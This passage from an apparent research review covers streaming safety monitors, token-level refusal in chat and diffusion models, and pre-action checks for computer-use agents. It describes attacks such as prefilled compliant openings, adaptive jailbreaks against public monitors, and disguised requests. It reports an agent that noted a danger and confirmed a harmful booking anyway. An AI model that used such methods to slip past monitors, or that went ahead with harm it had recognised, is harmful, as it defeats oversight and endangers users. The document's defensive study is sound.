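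Results varied a good deal between test sets. On one that includes the model's written reasoning, where the risk often emerges gradually, the monitor flagged only 55% of unsafe answers in the first sentence but 90% by the second. Sentences are counted from the start of the answer, which may come before any harmful content, so a flag after the first sentence isn't necessarily too late. With a buffer, the monitor has to flag the first harmful sentence before releasing it, and these figures don't show whether it does.

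Buffering adds little delay if the monitor is fast. In the team's simulation, an average answer had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check would add $16 \times 36 = 576$ milliseconds. If the model keeps generating during the checks, only the final check adds a delay, of 36 milliseconds. This is because the model, at 160 tokens per second, takes about 62 milliseconds to generate the next ten tokens, so each earlier check finishes before the next piece is ready. At 320 tokens per second, the model generates pieces faster than the monitor can check them, and the delay rises to about 100 milliseconds.

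In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) check every token before release. Their monitor reads the chat model's internal states, choosing which layers to use for each token, and accumulates evidence as the answer grows. They report results that match or exceed those of earlier monitors. But they trained a separate detector for each combination of model and dataset, so the results provide little evidence of how the monitor would handle unfamiliar kinds of harm.

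A buffer can give a guarantee only when the rule is simple enough to check exactly. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a system that holds back the piece of text that would complete a violation. Its results are the same as those from checking the full text, but only for a narrow policy written out in advance, and it can't detect paraphrases, which a trained monitor can.

### What happens when attackers adapt?

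Nearly all of these tests use fixed collections of harmful answers, whereas a real attacker can try different approaches and see which ones get through. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) calls an attack adaptive if the attacker uses a monitor's output to design it, and points out that a public monitor with fixed behaviour is especially vulnerable because an attacker can practise on an exact copy. *FreoStream* (2026) lists weaker protection against jailbreaks among the main limitations of streaming monitors, along with a tendency to block sensitive but harmless content.

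In the most demanding test of these checks, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic offered people bounties for finding universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that work on most questions in a dangerous field. The participants attacked the running system, so they could adapt to what it blocked. The system's monitor reads the user's request and the model's answer, checking the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. A linear probe screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines the probe with a larger classifier.

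The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that produced answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. This result is much stronger evidence than a high score on a fixed test set, though a method that works on only one or two questions could still do harm. Expert testers outside the bounty programme had used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for an earlier version without the probes.

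Checking the answer matters because some attacks hide the request so well that the prompt looks harmless. Cunningham and colleagues found that such attacks often become detectable once the model starts reassembling the request in its answer, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised a request from its own restatement. When they replaced separate monitors for the prompt and the answer with one that reads both together, serious vulnerabilities fell from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000. The drop could easily be due to chance, since 226,000 attempts at the earlier rate would produce two or fewer about one time in five.

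### How often should a check run?

Suppose a check runs every $c$ tokens, the model writes $\ell$ more tokens while the check runs, and the screen stays $b$ tokens behind the model. If the first harmful content is complete at token $D$ and the next check recognises it, the halt comes in time when

$$c\,\lceil D/c \rceil + \ell - b < D.$$

The first term is the position of the first check at or after token $D$. In the invented example where a model delivers harmful content at token 60 and there is no buffer, checking every 100 tokens catches it 40 tokens too late, at token 100, and checking every 25 tokens catches it 15 tokens too late, at token 75. A buffer of $c + \ell$ tokens is long enough wherever the harmful content falls.

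Without a buffer, harmful content is equally likely to appear anywhere between two checks, so checks every 100 tokens leave an average wait of about 50 tokens. More frequent checks shorten the wait, but their false alarms add up, as they do for a model that can refuse at any token. If each check has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless answer, the totals for a 2,000-token answer are:

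| Tokens between checks | Average wait | Number of checks | Chance of a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | about 50 tokens | 20 | 2.0% |
| 25 | 12 tokens | 80 | 7.7% |
| 1 | none | 2,000 | 86% |

The last row is too pessimistic, because neighbouring checks cover almost the same text and so tend to make the same mistakes. If all the checks on an answer always agreed, the false-alarm rate would stay at 0.1% however many there were. Real monitors fall between that rate and the one in the last row, so developers should measure false alarms over whole answers, as Yu and colleagues do.

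Even a 2% false-alarm rate is high for a service whose users are mostly harmless. If 100 answers in a million were harmful, a monitor with this rate would stop about 20,000 harmless answers and catch at most 100 harmful ones. Anthropic's second stage addresses this problem, because a false alarm from the first stage leads only to a closer check.

Requiring two flags in a row, as Kavumba and colleagues do, also reduces false alarms. This delays intervention by one token if the monitor checks every token, and by 100 tokens if it checks every 100. A buffer is therefore usually better than very frequent checks, since it lets a slower, more accurate monitor act before the user sees anything.

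### Asking an agent before an irreversible click

A buffer can hold back text, but a computer-use agent, which operates websites and programs for a user, does harm through its actions. The equivalent check for an agent comes just before an action it can't undo. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested such a check in November 2026.

The tasks look harmless at every step. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another shows that the session uses a tub at 40 °C. The agent can recognise the harm only by combining the two facts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the harmful booking in 78% of such tasks without written reasoning and in 52% with it. When the user's instruction stated the danger explicitly, the rates fell to 7% and 2%.

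The researchers then replayed the runs up to the page where the next click would confirm the booking. They let the agent continue in one copy of the runs, and in the other they first asked it whether the action should go ahead as it stood. Asking this question reduced harmful bookings by 5 percentage points without reasoning and by 12 with it, and reduced the completion of harmless tasks by less than 3 points.

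The effect depended on where the agent had read about the client. When the information was in the booking-site record it was viewing, the agent answered that the action should stop in 29–45% of harmful tasks, and harmful bookings fell by 17–27 percentage points. When the information had come from an earlier email, the agent gave that answer in only 2–14% of harmful tasks.

One likely reason is that the agent could no longer see the email. It kept a text history of its own replies and actions, but only the two previous screenshots and none of its reasoning from earlier steps. Unless it had written the fact down in a reply, it could not recover it when the question was asked. A chat model still has access to every token of the request throughout its answer. For an agent, a check before an irreversible action would probably work better if the software also supplied the relevant facts from earlier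 screens.

An earlier reminder helped more, although the comparison isn't exact because the two experiments used separate runs. One sentence in the agent's standing instructions, telling it to look for anything on the screen that would make an action unsafe, reduced harmful bookings by about 22 points with or without reasoning. It also reduced completion of harmless tasks by 3 to 5 points. A warning that applies from the start gives the agent a chance to combine the facts while it can still see them.

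Missing information doesn't explain all the failures. When the researchers showed models with reasoning all the relevant pages and asked about the booking, the models said it should stop in 90–97% of harmful tasks and 9–15% of harmless ones. Most of the harmful bookings these models made were ones they rejected in this test. A later build of the same DeepSeek model wrote down the conflict in at least 81% of its harmful runs and then confirmed the booking anyway.

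Anthropic's and OpenAI's models made the harmful booking in at most 3.6% of runs, but for some of them this was partly because they completed fewer tasks overall, including harmless ones. Claude Opus 5.5 never made the harmful booking and completed 78% of the harmless tasks, while the open-weight and flagship models other than the specialised computer-use agents completed at least 92%.

### A readable signal may be hard to use

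In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether strengthening a danger signal that a probe can read makes the model act on it. They used medical messages, some of which described an emergency. Qwen2.5-7B recognised 65 of 144 dangerous cases in its answers, but a linear probe on its internal states separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982.

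The researchers tried several ways to correct the 79 cases that the model had missed. The most successful method on Qwen added a vector computed from the difference between detected and missed cases. At the highest strength tested, it corrected 19 of the missed cases, leaving 76% uncorrected, and made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. Amplifying 20 features associated with danger corrected none of the missed cases.

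The gap between reading and acting is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Half of the cases were written by a physician and were mostly dangerous, while the other half were real messages and nearly all harmless. A rule that only told the two sources apart would have an AUC of 0.83, so the probe may have relied partly on style. The steering vector also had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction that separates dangerous from harmless cases, so its failures don't show that the signal read by the probe is useless for steering. The task was also medical triage, and refusal may respond better to steering, as it did when Arditi and colleagues added their refusal direction.

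On Ministral-8B, inserting the header and letting the model respond still left 60% of the attacks successful, while a probe of the model's state at the same header left 2%. That state contained enough information to identify nearly all the harmful answers, even though the model often didn't refuse. Software that stops the output can use this information directly, so its errors depend on how accurately the probe reads the state and not on whether the model refuses.

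## Does a race describe refusal better than the alternatives?

A model that has written hundreds of tokens of a harmful answer will often refuse if software inserts a new assistant header. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that complying had won a race against refusing, because a finished race should rule out a later refusal. One of the two main alternatives is that the model has decided whether to refuse by the time it finishes processing the prompt, and the answer only carries out that decision. The other is that refusing and continuing compete again at every token, with odds that depend on the text so far.

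### What each account predicts

In the race account, only timing matters, so the wording of the answer affects the outcome only if it makes the harmful content come sooner. In the single-decision account, the answer can reveal the decision but can't change it.

The third account needs a rule for the odds. One simple version gives the chance $h_t$ that a refusal begins at token $t$ as

$$\log\frac{h_t}{1-h_t} = H_t + B_t - C_t,$$

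where $H_t$ is the strength of the harm signal, $B_t$ is how much the position favours a refusal, and $C_t$ is the pull of the existing text towards more of the same. In this invented example, the harm signal never changes:

| Position in the answer | $H_t$ | $B_t$ | $C_t$ | Chance of starting a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First token | 4 | 2 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Mid-sentence, after a promise to help | 4 | −4 | 5 | 0.7% |
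| Just after a new header, 500 tokens in | 4 | 2 | 3 | 95% |

The three accounts make different predictions about the cases that matter most:

| | Race | Single decision | Fresh competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplied opening | Works as a head start, whatever its wording | Has no effect, since the prompt is the same | Has an effect that depends on wording and position |
| Harm recognised late | Refusal follows after a fixed number of tokens | No refusal | Refusal is possible, and likelier at some positions |
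| Refusal deep in the answer | Arrives by itself once the stop process finishes | Never happens | Happens when the position or the pull changes |

In a loose sense, fresh competition has to be true of every autoregressive model, because these models choose each token from odds that depend on the text so far. With no limits on $H_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$, it could also fit any result. We should therefore test whether a simpler description, with one decision or two finishing times, predicts refusal just as well.

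Refusal is poorly described as a single decision fixed by the prompt. If it were one, supplying the opening of a response would have no effect, and Claude 3.5 Haiku would not have begun to comply with the bomb request and then refused. Chua and colleagues' untested claim that the prompt has already committed the model is close to this account.

A milder version is that the model decides whether to refuse whenever it reaches an assistant header, and that the decision takes effect through the next token. This explains why supplying the opening of a reply can make the model comply, and why adding a new header makes it refuse again. It doesn't explain Haiku, which refused without a new header, or the models trained with DeRTa, which sometimes refused after the 30th token.

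A decision at the first header may also rest on less information than a later decision. *Any-Depth Alignment* mapped Llama-3.1-8B's internal states in two dimensions and found harmful and harmless conversations mixed immediately after the prompt. Such a map can, however, hide differences that a probe would find.

### The hardest case for the race

Gemma-2-9B almost never refused when it continued a 500-token harmful opening, but it usually refused after a new header. The go process had therefore not finished in a sense that ruled out refusal.

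The race account could be defended by placing the finish line at the delivery point. Complying would then have won the first race, because the answer delivered harmful content long before token 500, and the header would start a second race. That is reasonable, but it leaves the first race unexplained. A stop process that loses still finishes, only too late. Logan's typists, for example, stopped after about one more key press. If Gemma's stop process was merely slow, refusals should have appeared somewhere in the harmful text or soon after it.

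The researchers searched 50 tokens for refusals, so they could have missed an extremely slow stop process. But the same model refused within 20 tokens after a header, which makes a stop time of several hundred tokens hard to believe.

This could still be a trigger failure under the race model, but trigger failures would then have to account for nearly all the cases. If they occur on 99% of trials, the model predicts a failure rate between 99% and 100% at every delay, so the finishing times explain almost nothing. The account would also have to explain why a header triggers the stop process when 500 tokens of harmful text do not.

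### Letting the stop process act on the go process

Psychologists have their own reasons for doubting that going and stopping are separate processes. *Production, Control, and Visual Guidance of Saccadic Eye Movements* describes the problem for eye movements. Neurons that shift the gaze interact with neurons that hold it still, yet the resulting behaviour looks like a race between independent processes, which is puzzling.

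Boucher, Palmeri and colleagues (2007), in *Inhibitory control in mind and brain*, proposed an interactive race to explain this. Their model has one go unit and one stop unit. The go unit's activation $g$ grows noisily, and the eye moves if it reaches a threshold. Leaving out some details, each step is

$$g_{t+1} = g_t + \mu - \beta s_t + \text{noise},$$

where $\mu$ is the input that drives the go unit, $s_t$ is the stop unit's activation and $\beta$ is the strength of its inhibition. The model fitted the data only if the inhibition came late and was strong. For most of the stopping time, the stop unit then has no influence on the go unit, so the two finishing times look independent. The interaction is confined to a brief period at the end.

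Logan, Yamaguchi and colleagues later proposed blocked-input models in *Inhibitory control in mind and brain 2.0*. In these models, stopping cuts off the input to the go unit, so $\mu$ drops to zero and the unit's activation stops growing.

Suppose the go unit needs an activation of 100 and gains 10 per step, so it normally finishes at step 10. If stopping blocks the input at step 6, the activation stays at 60. If the stop unit instead subtracts 25 per step from then on, the activation falls by 15 per step. The eye doesn't move in either case because the activation never reaches 100.

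Wiecki and Frank's circuit model also temporarily raises the threshold for all responses when they conflict, which gives the slower, controlled response time to win. A language model can't pause like this, since it can delay only by writing more tokens.

### Does independence hold in people?

*Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks* (Bissett, Jones and colleagues, 2021) tested context independence, the assumption that a stop signal leaves go times unchanged. The study used 860,568 trials from 675 people in 25 experimental conditions. It compared the response time on each failed stop with that on the trial just before, which had no stop signal. This removes the effect of people gradually slowing down or speeding up.

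The race model predicts that responses on failed stops will be faster than ordinary responses, especially at short delays. But at delays under 200 ms, they were slower on average. Ordinary trigger failures can't explain this, because if the stop process never starts, the go process runs alone and should take its usual time.

Failed stops are rare at short delays, so the effect was statistically significant in only 6 of the 25 conditions individually, but it was significant when all of them were analysed together. It also matters in practice, because about half of the stop trials had delays of 200 ms or less, and removing delays under 200 ms significantly shortened the estimated stopping time in 24 conditions.

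Bissett and colleagues considered that short delays may be a special case, perhaps because the two processes compete for attention when they start close together. Another possible explanation is that stopping is sometimes too weak, whatever the delay, and only slows the go process without preventing the response. In the example above, weak inhibition might subtract 6 units per step and leave a gain of 4. The go unit would then finish at step 22 if inhibition begins at step 2, and at step 13 if it begins at step 8, compared with step 10 without inhibition. Weak inhibition therefore slows responses most when it begins early, which matches the data. The team reproduced this pattern in simulations with hand-picked settings, and described the simulations as preliminary.

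Other researchers read the evidence differently. *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* explores whether context independence could still hold if go and stop times are correlated within a trial. *Proactively Adjusting Stopping* found no violation in four checks, possibly because its go task was simpler. *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* reports that failed stops were slower on average for 6.2% of 8,464 adolescents. That comparison pools all delays and detects only severe violations. *OSARI, an Open-Source Anticipated Response Inhibition Task* lists many studies on each side and says the reason for the disagreement is unknown.

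For chat models, violations of the independent race at short delays are the most worrying. A plainly harmful request has a delay of zero, so applying the independent race to refusal means using it where it works worst in people.

### Can a modified race explain refusal?

An interactive race could explain much more of the evidence from language models. The safety and continuation heads that Deng and colleagues found behave roughly like two competing units, though the experiments don't show that one group inhibits the other. Both groups might simply push next-token scores in opposite directions.

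Blocked input may explain the header's effect. If the model continues because a passage is unfinished, starting a new turn removes much of what makes it continue. But in the psychological model the stop process blocks the input, whereas here outside software does. PRESTO, the training method that penalises attention to a harmful opening, comes closer to teaching a model to block its own input.

In the psychological models, the stop process suppresses the go process. Explaining the effect of a supplied opening seems to require the reverse, with compliant text suppressing refusal. Researchers could add this to an interactive race model by weakening the stop unit as compliant text accumulates. The result would be hard to distinguish from a model in which compliance and refusal compete afresh at each token, because in both the odds at each token would depend on the text so far.

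One possible remaining difference is that a person's go process can be far advanced before anything is visible, so two people who look equally still can be at different stages. A language model has no such hidden progress, because its stored states are computed from the tokens. The same model given the same text has the same odds of refusing next, however that text was produced. Any "activation" that builds up during an answer must therefore be a function of the text. This favours fresh competition as a description of the mechanism, though a race could still be a good summary if that function turned out to be simple.

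The independent race also predicts that harmful answers should reach the harmful content sooner than uninterrupted ones. Under weak inhibition, where refusal is present but too weak, they should instead reach it later, perhaps after more warnings and hesitant introductions.

### Refusal signals that fade in diffusion models

An autoregressive model writes its answer in order, so it is hard to tell whether a token's effect on refusal depends on when it is written or where it appears. Diffusion language models separate the two. At each denoising step, they predict every masked position but make only some of the predictions permanent, so a word near the end can be settled before the first word.

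Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, followed refusal words through this process in LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-v0-Instruct-7B. They counted a refusal signal if such a word was the top prediction at any of the first 16 positions, even if the model later chose something else. They also measured the longest unbroken run of steps over which the signal lasted before the position became fixed:

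| Model and answer | Signal appears | Refusal word becomes fixed | Average persistence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2.0% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

Refusal briefly became the leading candidate at some point in nearly every unsafe answer, but it rarely stayed in the lead. This fits a competition that the model reruns at each step as more of the text becomes fixed. It also suggests that unsafe answers from these two models don't usually result from a failure to produce a refusal signal.

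Some of the contrast may come from the measurements. The team removed words from its refusal list if they were common in answers to harmless prompts, but those prompts were all programming tasks, so words common in ordinary prose could have remained and inflated the 98% and 96%. A signal also can't persist after its position becomes fixed, so if unsafe answers fix their opening words earlier, persistence will be shorter even if the signal was equally strong until then. The persistence measure counted a signal as present once refusal words reached a combined probability of only about 0.6% in LLaDA and 0.2% in Dream.

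The interventions are more informative. Wang and colleagues placed a short compliant phrase at different positions before denoising began. In LLaDA, the share of unsafe answers rose from 1.3% to 93.9% with the phrase at the start, and to 29.7% with it three-quarters of the way through. In Dream, the same placements raised the share from 1.9% to 74.1% and 5.1%, respectively. Both time and position matter, and position matters more in Dream.

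A phrase supplied that late in the answer does little to favour compliance in the text before it. In one of the paper's examples, LLaDA's answer opens with a refusal and then gives harmful instructions after the supplied phrase. Local competition can produce such an answer more easily than a single decision or a race with only one winner, because the surrounding text favours refusal in one place and compliance in another.

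The team also built a decoding method that fixes a refusal word once its signal has stayed strong for three steps. On HarmBench, the share of unsafe answers fell from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream. A larger improvement might be expected if fading signals were the main cause of failure, but the method does not act on signals that vanish within three steps. A diffusion model can change its prediction for a position many times before fixing it. Ordinary chat models are autoregressive and make one pass per token, so the same fading may not occur in them.

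### A proposed experiment

A decisive test needs a stop signal that arrives at a controlled point in the answer. Existing inhibition tests for language models don't provide one. *CogBattery* (2026) gave models a written go/no-go task, which has no delayed stop signal. None of the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters responded on a no-go trial, whereas people responded on 21% of them, but the written task leaves out the time pressure.

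Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) offer a better template in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*. They inserted new information at points from 10% to 90% of the way through a model's reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. Performance fell by up to 60% when the information came late. Adding a short piece of guidance removed this drop on two easier mathematics sets, so the models had apparently failed to accept or use the update on those problems, rather than passed a point of no return.

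The following experiment is a proposal, and its numbers are invented. A user asks for help getting back into an email account. After the model has written $r$ tokens of its answer, software pauses it and inserts a one-sentence case note. In the harmful version of the note, the account belongs to a neighbour who hasn't given permission, while in the harmless version it belongs to the user. The two notes have the same length and final token, and the text before them is identical.

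Researchers can use the harmless version to measure how soon the model gives usable instructions when it has no reason to refuse, without altering its internal states. They would use only requests that the model nearly always helps with when the prompt contains the harmless note and nearly always refuses when it contains the harmful one.

They would then vary these conditions:

- **Delay:** the note arrives after 10, 20, 40 or 80 answer tokens, or in the prompt.
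- **Opening:** the first ten tokens are supplied and are neutral, mildly helpful or a firm promise to finish the task.
- **Introduction:** the model writes its usual introduction or one that is 20 tokens longer.
- **Position:** the note arrives in mid-sentence or at the end of a sentence, with or without a new assistant header.

Agent software often starts a new model turn, with a new header, after each outside message. The new turn could restore refusal by itself, so the main conditions should insert the note within the same turn.

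Suppose 10% of the harmless answers give usable instructions by token 25 and 60% do so by token 45, and that refusal takes five tokens. The accounts then predict these changes in the rate of harmful answers:

| Change | Race | Single decision | Fresh competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move the note from token 20 to token 40 | Rises from 10% to 60% | Stays near 100% | Rises |
| Keep the note at token 40 and add 20 tokens of introduction | Falls from 60% to 10% | Stays near 100% | Falls, perhaps by less |
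| Replace the neutral opening with a promise, with delivery times matched | No change | No change | Rises |
| Add a new header after the note | No change | No change, unless each header starts a new decision | Falls |

Researchers would plot the refusal rate against the delay for each request separately, because averaging requests that have sharp thresholds at different delays can produce a smooth curve. About 200 continuations per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harmful-answer rates of 10% and 20%. The sampling temperature should stay fixed.

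The experiment would also need several controls. Runs without a note would show whether the interruption itself changes the answer. To avoid the problem Wu and colleagues found, the instructions should tell the model that genuine case notes may arrive, and the model should be asked in a separate copy of each run whose account it is. Recognition may come later than the note, so a probe trained on matched notes could estimate how many tokens pass before the harm becomes readable.

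### Results that would refute each account

The independent race would be wrong if a firm promise made harmful answers more common at the same delay and with the same delivery times, or if the stop time estimated at one delay predicted the wrong rates at the others. A constant rate of trigger failures could account for a high failure rate at short delays, but not if the rate of trigger failures changed with the wording of the opening. If harmful answers reached usable instructions later than harmless ones, an interactive race with weak inhibition would be a better explanation.

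The single-decision account would fail if the model often refused after a late note. If these refusals came only after a new header, the version in which the model decides at every header could still be right. Refusals in the middle of a turn would count against that version too.

The experiment can test fresh competition only if researchers fix its rule beforehand. They could estimate the effects of the harm signal, the position and the opening from half of the conditions, then use the rule to predict refusal rates in the other half. Poor predictions would refute that rule. If the wording and the header made no difference and all the curves shifted with delivery time, the race would predict refusal equally well with fewer assumptions.
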